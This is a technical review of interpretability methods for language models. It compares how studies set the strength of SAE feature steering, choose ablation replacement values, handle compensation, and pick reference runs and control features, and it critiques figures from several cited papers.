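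Plateaus also complicate comparisons between directions. If a feature's curve leaves its plateau at 5 units and that of a random control direction does so at 9, comparing the two at 7 units makes the feature look uniquely effective, while comparing them at 12 may make them look alike. The strength at which each curve starts to rise is then more informative than the difference between the curves at a single strength.

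Normalisation contributes to the damage at the upper end of the curve. Llama rescales the state to a standard size before each layer's computations, so a large addition along one direction shrinks everything else the layers receive. According to Louapre's measurements, the state at layer 15 is roughly 15 units long. If the added vector is at right angles to the state, adding 8.5 units raises the length to √(15² + 8.5²) = 17.2, and rescaling then shrinks the original contents to 87% of their former size. Adding 47.7 units, ten times the feature's maximum, shrinks them to 30%. The other features, including those that represent the user's question, then have less than a third of their usual influence on the next layer.

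### Units of strength

Researchers have expressed strength as a multiple of the feature's current activation, a multiple of its maximum activation, and a fraction of the length of the residual stream vector. The next table converts five settings of the Eiffel Tower feature between these units. It assumes that the researcher clamps the feature, that the vector has a length of 15, and, for the second column, that the feature's natural activation is 3. The last column shows how far the edit moves the vector at a token where the feature was inactive, divided by the vector's length.

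| Activation after the edit | Multiple of an activation of 3 | Multiple of the maximum (4.77) | Fraction of the state's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| 8.5 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
| 23.9 | 8.0 | 5 | 1.6 |
| 47.7 | 15.9 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 477 | 159 | 100 | 32 |

Louapre's best strength, in the second row, is nearly twice the feature's natural maximum but smaller than the state it modifies. The third and fourth rows correspond to the range he attributes to Anthropic, five to ten times the maximum. On Llama, even 20 units, about four times the maximum, almost always produced gibberish, and Louapre could not explain why Claude stayed coherent at much higher strengths.

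The choice of unit may explain this. The Eiffel Tower feature's maximum is 32% of the state's length, so ten times that maximum is more than three times the state's length and overwhelms it. If the Golden Gate feature's maximum were only 5.7% of the length of Claude's state, ten times that would be 57% of the state's length, the same proportion Louapre used. Shrinkage could also contribute, since Anthropic's SAEs used the usual sparsity penalty, which can make them underestimate a feature's maximum, and ten times an underestimated maximum is less extreme than it sounds. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this, because the model's internal states are not public.

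Expressing strength as a multiple of the feature's maximum activation shows whether an edit is within the feature's natural range, but the result depends on the texts used to find the maximum and on the SAE's scale. A fraction of the state's length is a better guide to how much an edit disturbs the network, and allows comparisons between features and random directions, which have no natural maximum. Multiples of the current activation give the relative size of an edit at one token, but are undefined where the feature is inactive. A study can avoid most of the ambiguity by reporting the distance in raw units, the feature's maximum and the typical length of the state, from which readers can calculate the rest.

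### Differences between features and layers

Ronge and colleagues tested whether steering generalises beyond well-chosen demonstrations. They used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with a separate SAE for each layer, and compared steered and unsteered 70-token continuations of short prompts. The table gives some of their results.

| Feature (layer) | Coefficient | Change in the output |
|---|---|---|
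| Coffee (18) | 2 | Favourite drink changes from a margarita to coffee |
| Tennis (16) | 1 | Favourite sport changes from baseball to soccer |
| Tennis (16) | 2 | Favourite sport changes to tennis |
| Coffee and health (15) | 5 | Favourite drink changes to coffee |
| Coffee and health (15) | 6 | Hot tea comes first, then coffee |
| Coffee and health (15) | 8 | Hot tea comes first, and the syntax starts to fail |
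| Pigeons and airborne topics (18) | 2, 5 and 10 | Example of a bird changes from hummingbird to American robin |
| "Would have" and similar phrases (19) | 15 | Plain statements become hypothetical ones |

The tennis and coffee results suggest that a stronger edit can produce a different effect, not just a larger one. For the second coffee feature, raising the coefficient from 5 to 6 replaced the expected drink with another. The pigeon feature's output, by contrast, stays the same over a fivefold range of strengths but never matches the feature's label.

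The researchers acknowledge that these are selected examples, and they generated the text with one fixed random seed. When text is sampled, a small disturbance can change which likely word is chosen, so "soccer" at a coefficient of 1 may have nothing to do with the tennis feature. Repeated samples and a control edit of the same size would help to show whether it does. The examples are better evidence that steering can fail than of how often it fails.

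The meaning of the coefficients is also somewhat unclear, because Ronge and colleagues describe them in two ways. In the main text, the steered value is the feature's normal output plus that output multiplied by the coefficient, so a coefficient of 2 triples an active feature, −1 ablates it and −2 reverses its sign. In the appendix, the coefficients multiply the feature's vector directly, which would add a fixed amount even where the feature is inactive.

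The coffee result does not rule out that the feature's activation was multiplied. Although the prompt "My favorite drink is" does not mention coffee, the feature also activates on the marker that opens every text, and scaling would amplify it there.

Louapre found that the length of the state roughly equals the layer number in the instruction-tuned version of the same model. If the coefficients are additions along directions of length one, we can compare them with that length. On that assumption, the first coffee feature changed the favourite drink with an addition of only 0.11 times the state's length. Ronge and colleagues report that some features had no influence until the coefficient reached 10 or more, which at layer 18 would be at least 0.56 times the length. No single strength would suit both kinds of feature, whether a study sets it in raw units or relative to the state.

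Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, tended to cause chaotic output in early layers and had little influence in late ones. Part of this pattern may again come from measuring strength in fixed units. If the state's length is about equal to the layer number, 8 units is 2.7 times that length at layer 3 but only 0.26 times at layer 31. A fair comparison of layers would use equal fractions of the state's length, or a full sweep of strengths at each layer.

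### Choosing the strength by its results

Given such differences, many researchers try several strengths for each feature and keep the best. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale in *AXBENCH*. They compared methods of making two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, write about a given concept. They used two layers per model and 500 concepts per layer. They set the strength of each edit by multiplying the feature's maximum activation by a factor. For each concept, they sampled ten instructions and generated answers at 14 factors, then used five instructions to choose the best factor and the other five to score it. The score was the same kind of harmonic mean that Louapre later adopted.

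Steering with SAE features scored 0.165 out of 2 on average, against 0.239 for directions calculated as a difference between two averages and 0.894 for prompting. For every steering method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as the steering factor rose. Mention of the concept rose and then fell in the earlier layer of each model, but mostly kept rising in the later one. At a high factor, a stimulation effect could therefore be past its peak in one layer and still growing in another.

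Wu and colleagues also tried clamping, with factors from 0.4 to 100, and the average score fell to 0.088. Louapre, however, found that clamping worked better than adding. One possible reason is that adding 8.5 units to a feature already at 4.77 brings it to 13.3, well into the range where his model broke down, while clamping holds it at 8.5.

On Gemma, clamping with very small factors and with very large ones had similar effects, increasing mention of the concept and reducing relevance. The researchers don't explain why, but the result means that a larger factor can't be assumed to have a larger effect.

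The choice of factors may have put features with a narrow useful range at a disadvantage. If a Gemma feature behaved like Louapre's, with a useful range of about one to two times its maximum, only three of the 14 clamping factors (1.2, 1.6 and 2.0) would fall inside it. Five answers per factor are also few for finding a peak, since Louapre's harmonic mean was still very noisy with 50 prompts at each strength. Some of the chosen factors were probably not the best ones, which would lower the scores of every method that needs a factor, but not those of prompting, which does not need one. The gap between steering and prompting is probably too large for this to explain all of it, but the exact figures for steering are less reliable as a result.

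Using separate instructions for the final score was still important. Suppose a feature has no effect, and each of 14 strengths gives a measured effect of zero plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of the 14 will be about 0.17 on average. A researcher who chose the strength and measured S on the same instructions would therefore find a stimulation effect where none exists. Ablation to zero has only one strength, so A would not be inflated in this way, and the asymmetry D would be positive even though the feature has no effect.

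Using new prompts removes this bias, but S is still the height of a curve near its peak, while A comes from a point fixed in advance. This compares how much the feature can do at its best setting with how much the model loses without it.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, attribute part of the poor result for SAEs to the choice of features. Researchers usually select a feature by the texts that activate it, which may reveal little about its influence on what the model writes. Arad et al. therefore give each feature an output score. They first project the feature's decoder direction straight onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then stimulate the feature strongly while the model reads the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measure how probable the most strongly promoted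 of those tokens becomes. The score also depends on that token's rank.

Output scores for 100 random features from every layer of the two Gemma 2 models were close to zero in the first half of the network and higher in the last third. The researchers then stimulated the features with 12 factors from 0.2 to 20 and generated short continuations of 50 neutral openings. Across all features, the continuations contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to 1.1 to 1.4, while removing the same number of features at random did not raise it.

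Two of their examples have very different curves. A feature at layer 8 that responds to the word "primary" has an output score of nearly zero. Weak and medium stimulation produced ordinary sentences, and strong stimulation made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature at layer 22 with an output score of 0.81 made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair at the best strength, and repeat the word "hair" when the strength was too high. Both features have a large effect at the highest strengths, but only the second also adds its concept to normal text at a lower strength.

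On the AxBench concepts, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the 9-billion-parameter model's score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing their filtered results with Wu and colleagues' scores of 0.191 and 0.140. Compared with their own unfiltered results, the gains are 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. The rest of the difference arose before filtering, as they used a different language model as judge, a different unit of strength and probably different instructions. Filtering also drops the concepts whose features score badly, while the competing methods' averages include all concepts. The results support selecting features by their effect on output, though the benefit is smaller than the reported two- to threefold improvement.

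Arad and colleagues use an unusual unit of strength. They multiply their factor by the largest activation of any feature at that moment and add the result to the chosen feature. Suppose the strongest feature on a prompt has an activation of 50 and the chosen feature never exceeds 5. A factor of 1 then adds ten times the chosen feature's maximum. The output score uses a factor of 10, so in this case it would measure the response at a hundred times the maximum. Researchers can calculate such a score quickly, but it mainly describes the response to very strong stimulation.

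Selecting features for high output scores biases a comparison of their ablation and stimulation effects. A high output score means that strong stimulation has a visible effect, so S tends to be large for the selected features, but nothing in the procedure favours a large A. Selecting features by their ablation effects would bias the comparison towards a large A instead.

### What strong edits can show

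The best reason to use strong stimulation is that it makes weak effects detectable. In Louapre's larger test, with 400 answers in each group, a difference had to be about 0.14 standard deviations to be statistically significant. This threshold shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an effect a tenth as large would take about 40,000 answers per group. If the effect grows linearly with the strength of the edit, making the edit ten times stronger would make it detectable with 400.

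The sweeps give little support for that assumption when the outcome is generated text. Louapre's feature scored about 0.75 for mentioning the tower at 8.5 units. A straight line from zero through that point predicts 0.26 at 3 units, which is well within the natural range. The measured score there was close to zero, so the strong edit did not magnify an effect that was already visible at ordinary activations. At ten times the maximum, the same line predicts 4.2 on a scale that ends at 2, while the output would be gibberish.

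A smaller effect may still exist below the threshold, in the logits. Researchers can look for it without a strong edit, because logits on a fixed prompt have no sampling noise and even a small change from an edit of natural size is measurable. Guo and colleagues, who measured outcomes of this kind, found the linear prediction badly wrong at five times the feature's maximum. There is therefore little reason to go far beyond the maximum for questions about the next word. Strong edits are easier to justify when the outcome appears only in long answers, such as a tendency towards social bias, because there is no single logit to measure.

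The objection matters more for some claims than for others. Someone who wants to control a model needs to know what happens at the strength they will use, whether or not that strength is natural. The Golden Gate demonstration is good evidence for claims about control. If the claim is that the model itself uses the feature to produce a behaviour, an effect at ten times the feature's natural maximum is weak evidence, because the later layers are responding to a state that ordinary text never produces. Some features for known and unknown entities, for instance, change the model's answers only when stimulated beyond their natural range.

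A sweep can help show whether the effect of strong stimulation reflects the feature's ordinary role, provided it includes several strengths between zero and the feature's maximum activation. If the effect already appears in that range and grows steadily above it, the strong edit probably magnifies something the model does anyway. If the effect stays flat up to the maximum, even when measured in logits, and rises only above it, the stimulation result shows what the direction can be made to do, and its difference from the ablation effect is weak evidence about the feature's ordinary role.

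## Experiments on ablation

Unlike stimulation, ablation doesn't require a researcher to choose a factor or coefficient, but it does require a value to replace the removed activation. The later layers respond to this value as well as to the loss of the feature, so the ablation effect A, the total gap and the asymmetry all depend on it.

### Four replacement values

In zero ablation, the researcher runs the model up to the chosen layer, subtracts the feature's whole contribution from the state, and runs the remaining layers. This tests whether the outcome depends on the feature being active at all. Zero is a natural value for an SAE feature, which is inactive on most tokens, but may be unnatural for an attention head or a unit (one of the individual numbers in the state). If a unit is never near zero on ordinary text, zeroing it removes information and gives the later layers a state they have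 never received before.

Mean ablation replaces the activation at every edited token with its average over a reference dataset. This tests whether the outcome depends on how the activation varies from one input to another.

In resample ablation, the researcher runs the model on a second input, records the activation, and writes it into the run on the first input. The replacement is therefore always a value that the model produces naturally. The result shows whether the outcome depends on what differs between the two inputs. That may be almost everything if the second input is random, or a single word if the researcher has matched the two.

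Optimal ablation, the subject of *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), replaces a feature's value with the constant that does the least damage. The researcher chooses a measure of loss, runs the model on a dataset with a trial constant, and adjusts the constant to make the loss as low as possible. The damage that remains is the ablation effect, an estimate of how much worse the model performs when the feature is fixed at its best constant instead of varying. Suppose a feature is at 0 on half the inputs and at 10 on the other half. Its mean of 5 never occurs naturally, and the later layers may handle it badly, in which case the best constant could be 0, 10 or something else.

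On the same data and the same measure of loss, optimal ablation can never do more damage than zero or mean ablation, because it uses the constant that gives the lowest loss, and zero and the mean are both constants. If a researcher comparing ablation with stimulation picks the stimulation strength with the largest effect and the replacement value with the smallest effect, both choices increase the asymmetry D.

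### A silent feature and a unit with a large mean

Suppose an SAE feature has an activation of 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest, while a unit has an activation of 18 on half of all tokens and 22 on the other half. Increasing either activation by 1 raises the outcome by 0.1 logits. In the table comparing the ablations, the first three rows show effects and means based on these values, and the last three show the average squared change in activation over all tokens.

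| Quantity | Usually silent feature | Unit with a large mean |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.05 | 20 |
| Effect of zero ablation at the highest activation | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Effect of mean ablation at the highest activation | 0.495 | 0.2 |
| Average squared change, zero ablation | 0.25 | 404 |
| Average squared change, mean ablation | 0.2475 | 4 |
| Average squared change, random resampling | 0.495 | 8 |

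The effects of zero and mean ablation differ by 1% for the feature, because its mean activation is almost zero, but by a factor of eleven for the unit. Doubling the unit's activation from 22 to 44 raises the outcome by 2.2 logits, so the asymmetry between stimulation and ablation is 0 with zero ablation and 2.0 with mean ablation.

For any feature, the average squared change in activation is the variance plus the squared mean under zero ablation, the variance under mean ablation, and twice the variance under random resampling. Resampling changes the silent feature more than zeroing does because it switches the feature on at silent tokens as often as it switches it off at active ones. Resampling therefore partly stimulates the feature, which makes it an awkward choice for the ablation arm of a comparison.

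Mean ablation clamps the activation at its mean, so its effects can cancel out across inputs, as they can with any other clamp. For the unit, the falls from 22 to 20 and the rises from 18 to 20 give an average change of zero in the outcome. The same happens with any feature whose effect per unit of activation is constant, however large, as long as the test inputs have the same mean activation as the reference dataset. A study that uses mean ablation should therefore measure something that does not cancel, such as the absolute change on each input.

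The choice of reference dataset can matter as much as the choice between zero and the mean. Suppose a refusal feature is nearly always inactive on ordinary text but has activations of 4, 5 and 6 on three harmful requests, and the model refuses whenever the activation exceeds 2. The mean over ordinary text is close to zero, and replacing the activations with it stops all three refusals. The mean over the harmful requests is 5, and replacing the activations with that changes them by only +1, 0 and −1, so the model still refuses every time. The second ablation removes only the differences between the requests and correctly shows that they don't affect refusal, but a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the feature has no effect.

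### Comparisons on real models

Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, compared zero and mean ablation in seven open models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 grammatical phenomena such as agreement between subject and verb. For each phenomenon, they used half of the pairs to find the 1% of units whose activations differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They then ablated those units and measured how often the model still gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in the other half.

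Across the phenomena, the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five of the models, but at only 0.766 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.541 in GPT-2 XL. The researchers link this difference to the units' mean activations. In the five models with high correlations, the means are close to zero (around 0.0001 or less), so the two methods make almost the same edit. In GPT-2, the means are often far enough from zero that the edits differ.

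The controls differ in a way that the high correlations don't show. The next table gives the average loss of accuracy over all seven models, in percentage points.

| Ablation of 1% of units | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

Mean ablation has nearly the same effect as zero ablation on the selected units, but the margin over random units falls by about two thirds. If the two methods also agree on random units in the five models with near-zero means, as they should, then almost all of the increase in the effect of ablating random units must come from Gemma and GPT-2, averaging about 14 points each. Mean ablation of random units would then be very damaging in those two models, and the claim that the selected units are special would depend mostly on the zero-ablation results.

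This result contradicts the usual expectation that the mean is the less disruptive replacement. One possible reason is that the researchers took the means only at the last token of grammatical sentences, and a value that is typical there may be unusual in the middle of a sentence. Using grammatical sentences made sense because the replacement then removes the contrast the researchers had used to choose the units, but it also makes this mean different from an average over ordinary text.

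An informal experiment on Gemma 2 2B gives a more extreme case. A researcher trained an SAE on the state after layer 12 and found a feature that activates when a word or phrase repeats. To find out which attention head in that layer drives the feature, the researcher ablated the heads one at a time on 2,000 prompts that each contained a repeated token. Zeroing head 3 lowered the feature's activation by 57%, while zeroing head 6 lowered it by 12%. Replacing head 3's output with its mean raised the activation by 7%, and mean ablation did not lower it for any head with reported results. Head 3 therefore appears to drive the feature only under zero ablation.

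The researcher concluded that the zero ablation result was an artefact of an unnatural edit, but the data also allow another explanation. Every prompt contained a repetition, and the mean came from the same prompts, so head 3's average output may include the contribution that activates the feature. Mean ablation would then leave that contribution in place, as in the refusal example. How much of it remains depends on whether the average covers only the final token, where the repetition occurs, or every token in the prompt. Replacing head 3's output with its output on prompts without a repetition would help distinguish the two explanations. The experiment covers one feature at one layer, so it shows that the methods can disagree completely but not how often they do.

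Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, tested the replacement value for a different kind of ablation. They damaged models by setting weights, the fixed numbers that a network learns in training, to zero, and compared the resulting language errors with those of people with brain damage. In a check on Gemma 3 1B, they replaced the same weights with the mean of the whole weight matrix, of each row, or of each column. They then tested whether the difference in generated text between damage to the attention mechanism and damage to the MLP pointed the same way as under zeroing, using a cosine, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

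| Replacement | Size relative to the weights removed | Agreement with zeroing (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the whole matrix | 0.2% | 0.81 |
| Mean of each row | 2.5% | 0.38 |
| Mean of each column | 4.9% | 0.40 |

Roll and colleagues describe the results as qualitatively similar to zeroing, which fits the first row better than the other two. The first row is a weak test, since the mean of the whole matrix is almost zero. Row means are only 2.5% as large as the weights they replace, yet they changed the text surprisingly much, and the agreement dropped to 0.38. The models generated up to 80 tokens, always choosing the most probable one, so a slight change early in an answer could change the rest. Their next-token predictions were more stable. The distance from the intact model's predictions typically differed from the zeroing result by about 2% for the matrix mean and 17% for row means.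 Part of the disagreement between replacement values may therefore come from using generated text as the outcome.

The replacement value matters even more in studies of circuits, the sets of components that researchers propose as the mechanism for a task. To test a circuit, researchers usually ablate everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. If they use means over prompts for the task, the ablated components still supply whatever those prompts have in common, which may raise the circuit's score. Zero ablation removes this shared information but disturbs the model more. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) compares the methods of earlier circuit studies and finds that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. Two published scores may therefore differ because of the ablation method, even if the circuits are equally good.

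### Compensation

Ablating a feature that makes a large contribution may also have a small effect because other components respond to its removal, which is called compensation or self-repair. Unlike in the OR circuits described earlier, the backup need not be active before the ablation.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer changed its output to compensate. They named this the Hydra effect. They also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the most probable next token. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so might be expected to encourage backups. Their experiments concerned whole layers and the recall of facts, so the amount of compensation for a single SAE feature may be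 very different.

The two effects have different consequences for a comparison with stimulation. Suppose one attention layer adds 2.0 logits to the correct answer, a second adds 0.5, and a late MLP subtracts 40% of their sum. The answer's logit is then 2.5 × 0.6 = 1.5. If the second layer's contribution stays the same, ablating the first layer lowers the logit to 0.3, and doubling the first layer's contribution raises it to 2.7. Both interventions change the logit by 1.2, compared with 2.0 without the MLP, so the MLP shrinks both changes equally.

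Suppose the second layer reacts to the ablation by raising its contribution from 0.5 to 1.3. The logit falls only to 0.78, so the ablation effect is 0.72, although the removed layer was contributing 2.0. Doubling still has an effect of 1.2 if the second layer does not respond to it. The backup therefore accounts for the entire asymmetry of 0.48. A researcher could detect the backup by recording each component's contribution before and after the ablation.

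Normalisation can produce a weaker form of compensation without any backup, because removing a vector gives the rest of the state more weight when the model rescales it. If the state is 15 units long and the removed contribution is 5 units long and at right angles to the rest, the remainder is 14.1 units long, and rescaling gives it 6% more weight. If the remainder favours the same answer, this recovers part of the loss.

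### Fifteen name features

Researchers often infer redundancy from a small ablation effect without measuring compensation. Munigety (2026) made this inference in *From Correlation to Cause*, which studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives something, a task Chen and colleagues also used. Munigety measured the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. He trained an SAE with 1,024 features on the state after layer 9, at the final token, and looked for features that respond to a particular name when it is the correct answer. Each of the 16 names in the prompts had at least one such feature.

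Ablating one such feature lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when its name was the answer, and had almost no effect otherwise. Munigety then ablated more and more of these features together.

| Features ablated | Mean logit difference | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

Munigety concludes that the features contribute to the answer but are not necessary, and that the network has redundant pathways. The first conclusion is sound, but the second does not follow from the table. Each feature serves one name, so ablating ten of them affects only one relevant feature on most prompts. If the ten belong to different names and every name is equally common, the expected loss without any redundancy is 10/16 × 0.67 = 0.42, close to the actual loss of 0.39. For five features, the expected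 loss is 0.21 and the actual loss was 0.24. It is harder to explain this way why the loss stays flat between ten and fifteen features, unless the last five are weaker or repeat names already covered.

Accuracy is even less informative here because the correct name leads by more than 3 logits on average, so losing 0.67 rarely changes the answer. The entire drop to 98.4% occurs with the first feature, and a single error in 64 prompts would account for it. A better test of redundancy would ablate several features for the same name, on prompts where that name is the answer, and record how the other components respond. The 15 features account for only 31% of the variance in the state, compared with 99.7% for the full SAE, so the rest may carry a lot of information about the name.

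The ablation effect also depended on the wording of the prompts. When Munigety changed the sentence to the form "it was John who handed a ...", the features remained almost as active, but the average effect of ablating one fell from 0.89 to 0.42. However, results with the original wording also varied. Munigety had earlier found an effect of 0.67 rather than 0.89, and two measurements for the name Sid gave 0.34 and 0.85. Differences this large between samples make the drop less certain, though it appears in the average over ten features. They also weaken Munigety's finding that the most selective features have the smallest effects, which is based on a correlation of −0.56 across those ten.

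### Features for single tokens

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran ablations on a much larger scale. They studied features that respond to one word and its variants, because the expected effect of ablating them is easy to define. They zeroed each feature wherever it was active, measured the change in its word's logit, and compared this with the effect of zeroing other features of similar strength from the same SAE. Across seven combinations of model and SAE, zeroing the single-token features had a significantly larger effect in 178 of 208 layers.

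The average effects were often very small, particularly in early layers. The table gives the average reduction in logits for the first and last quarters of the layers in two Gemma models. GemmaScope is Google's collection of SAEs for these models, and BatchTopK is another way to train SAEs.

| Model and SAE | First quarter | Last quarter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, GemmaScope | 0.020 | 0.262 | 13 |
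| Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | 0.006 | 0.182 | 30 |
| Gemma 3 1B, GemmaScope | 0.010 | 0.043 | 4 |
| Gemma 3 1B, BatchTopK | 0.070 | 0.229 | 3 |

Ablations in early layers changed the later layers more, and the output less, than ablations in late layers did. Cho and colleagues suggest that early features pass information on, while late ones shape the output directly. The difference could also arise partly because the state tends to grow longer from layer to layer, as Louapre found in Llama, so zeroing a feature in a late layer may remove a longer vector. The outcome measure could contribute too, because it suits late features better. At a token where the feature for "dog" is active, the logit for "dog" measures how likely the model is to write "dog" next. An early feature may only record that the current word is "dog", so ablating it could damage the model's understanding of the sentence without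 changing that logit.

Cho and colleagues also report large differences between families of SAEs. After each ablation, they projected the edited state directly onto the vocabulary and checked whether the feature's word had kept roughly its former rank. The word did so for 96% to 98% of the features from LlamaScope, a set of SAEs for Llama models, but for only 62% to 71% of GemmaScope features in the two Gemma 2 models. They call this "recovery", but they measured the rank at the edited layer, before any later layer could respond, so this is not recovery in the sense of the Hydra effect. A high figure means that the rest of the state already pointed to the same word, or that the feature's contribution was too small to change the ranking.

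The comparison does not isolate the SAE family either. LlamaScope appears only with Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model of the same size, and GemmaScope only with Gemma, so the model changes along with the SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, moreover, the figure for GemmaScope was 91%. Better evidence comes from 627 pairs of features for the same words in the same Gemma models. Ablating the BatchTopK feature disturbed the later layers moderately more than ablating its GemmaScope counterpart, and the difference in the effect on the output was small. The effect of ablating a feature therefore depends partly on the SAE.

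### Whether ablation has a strength

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, chose ablation over steering "because it has no strength to tune". The argument has some force, because once a researcher decides to set one feature to zero at one layer, there is no range of coefficients to search for the largest effect. An SAE feature's natural activation also determines the size of the edit, so ablation to zero keeps the feature within its natural range.

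The decisions before that point still affect the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six: the kind of component, whether to edit the component or its connections, the replacement value, the tokens, whether to damage an intact run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to edit the circuit or everything else. Its example options allow 384 combinations, though some make little sense together. In Che and Li's experiments on refusal, the choice of layers and tokens alone changed the effect ninefold.

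The number of components is another setting that acts like a strength. Kryvosheieva and colleagues repeated their zero ablation with smaller and larger sets of units and found these average losses of accuracy, in percentage points:

| Share of units set to zero | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1% | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5% | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |

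The loss keeps growing as they ablate more units, but the part specific to the selected units is largest at 1%. At 5%, random damage accounts for most of the effect. This resembles a steering sweep, in which the intended effect peaks and then general damage takes over. Roll and colleagues varied severity by zeroing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in a matrix. In a 7-billion-parameter model, damaging a single layer produced no detectable language errors, but damaging several at once did. A researcher who tested only one layer could have concluded that the component was unimportant.

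Li's own experiments show how much the effect of ablating a feature depends on the SAE. Li trained five SAEs from different random starting points on the same layer of a vision model, paired features with similar decoder directions, and ablated the two members of each pair separately. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects on the model's output was at most half the size of the first effect. In three settings that differed in the model, the layer or the number of SAE features, 12%, 41% and 70% of pairs passed. With stricter or looser criteria, the lowest share ranged from 7.5% to 16.3%. These were image models, so the shares may not apply to language models.

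One of Li's checks shows why similar directions are not enough. Li kept every decoder direction but exchanged the parts of the encoder that determine when each feature is active. None of the 640 resulting pairs passed, although their directions were identical. The encoder calculates the activations, so it sets the ablation strength for each token. The researcher does not tune that strength, but it still varies between SAEs.

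A researcher can also deliberately vary the strength of an ablation by multiplying the feature's natural activation by 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 as well as by zero. These partial ablations trace the dose-response curve below the natural activation, as a stimulation sweep does above it. If the outcome barely changes until the activation is close to zero, the activation may only need to pass a threshold. If the outcome falls steadily at first and then levels off or rises again, a backup mechanism may have taken over. Full ablation alone can't distinguish these cases because it gives the same value for A in both.

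## Experiments on controls and outcome measures

The effect of ablating or stimulating a feature is measured as the difference between two runs, so the measured effect includes anything else that differs between them. A well-chosen reference run removes some of these other differences. Control edits show how much of the remaining effect any similar disturbance would produce, and the outcome measure determines which effects a study can detect.

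### Matching the reference run

If a researcher passes on the SAE's decoded state without adding the error term back, the edited run differs from the unedited run by the missing error term as well as by the edit.

Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 4.0 in the unedited model, of which the error term contributes 0.5 and the feature 0.3. Reconstruction alone lowers the logit to 3.5. Ablating the feature in the reconstruction then gives 3.2, and doubling it gives 3.8. The four quantities depend on the reference run as follows:

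| Reference run | A | S | G | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model (4.0) | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 | −1.0 |
| Reconstruction (3.5) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 |

Using the unedited model as the reference makes the measured ablation effect nearly three times too large and makes doubling the feature appear to suppress the answer it promotes.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) avoided this problem. It tested whether SHAP, which divides a model's output among its inputs, identifies the SAE features that matter when GPT-2 small processes film reviews. Its reference run encodes and decodes the state after layer 7 with the SAE without changing any feature. The paper compared both ablation to zero and stimulation by addition with this run. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (Hardy and Padó, 2026)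 also kept the SAE active in its reference run.

The other remedy is to add the error term back to the edited state and use the unedited model as the reference. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does this when it measures accuracy, but uses a reconstruction run when it measures changes in the logits. Under both remedies, the two runs being compared differ only by the feature's contribution. However, the remedies start from different states, so the later layers may respond differently. Adding the error back is usually better for claims about the original model. A reconstruction run measures the feature's effect in a model that the SAE has damaged, so a study that uses one should report how much worse that model performs.

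Neither remedy lets a researcher study the error term. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which examines how multilingual models commit to a language, notes that feature edits cannot change it. The paper therefore treats the SAE's relative fidelity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the error's length to the state's length, as a limit on what feature edits can establish. In the toy case from the first section, the error is 0.22 units long and the state is 5.16, so the fidelity is 0.96. A short error can still matter if it points in a direction that later layers use. If the error carries part of the feature's concept, adding it back leaves that part in place during the ablation.

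### Random and matched features

The simplest control, ablating random features from the same SAE, is weak because most features are inactive at any given token and zeroing an inactive feature does nothing. If 50 of 16,000 features are active, a random set of nine will include an active one only about 3% of the time. Almost any set of active features would therefore do more damage than this control.

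*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* solves this by using matched control features. It tests features that are active on at least 90% of a task's examples and compares them with 20 control sets, each containing the same number of other features with similar frequency and average activation. The table shows the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, for two kinds of SAE on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. The second row under TopK is the nine-feature example from the first section.

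| Task | ReLU SAE: selected | ReLU SAE: controls | TopK SAE: selected | TopK SAE: controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying from a repeated sequence | 4.3 | 1.7 | 34.9 | 4.3 |
| Giving the label for certain trigger words | 23.5 | 6.6 | 81.6 | 6.4 |
| Applying a rule about invented words | 28.7 | 5.6 | 52.9 | 4.3 |
| Translating a word | 10.1 | 1.3 | 27.1 | 1.8 |

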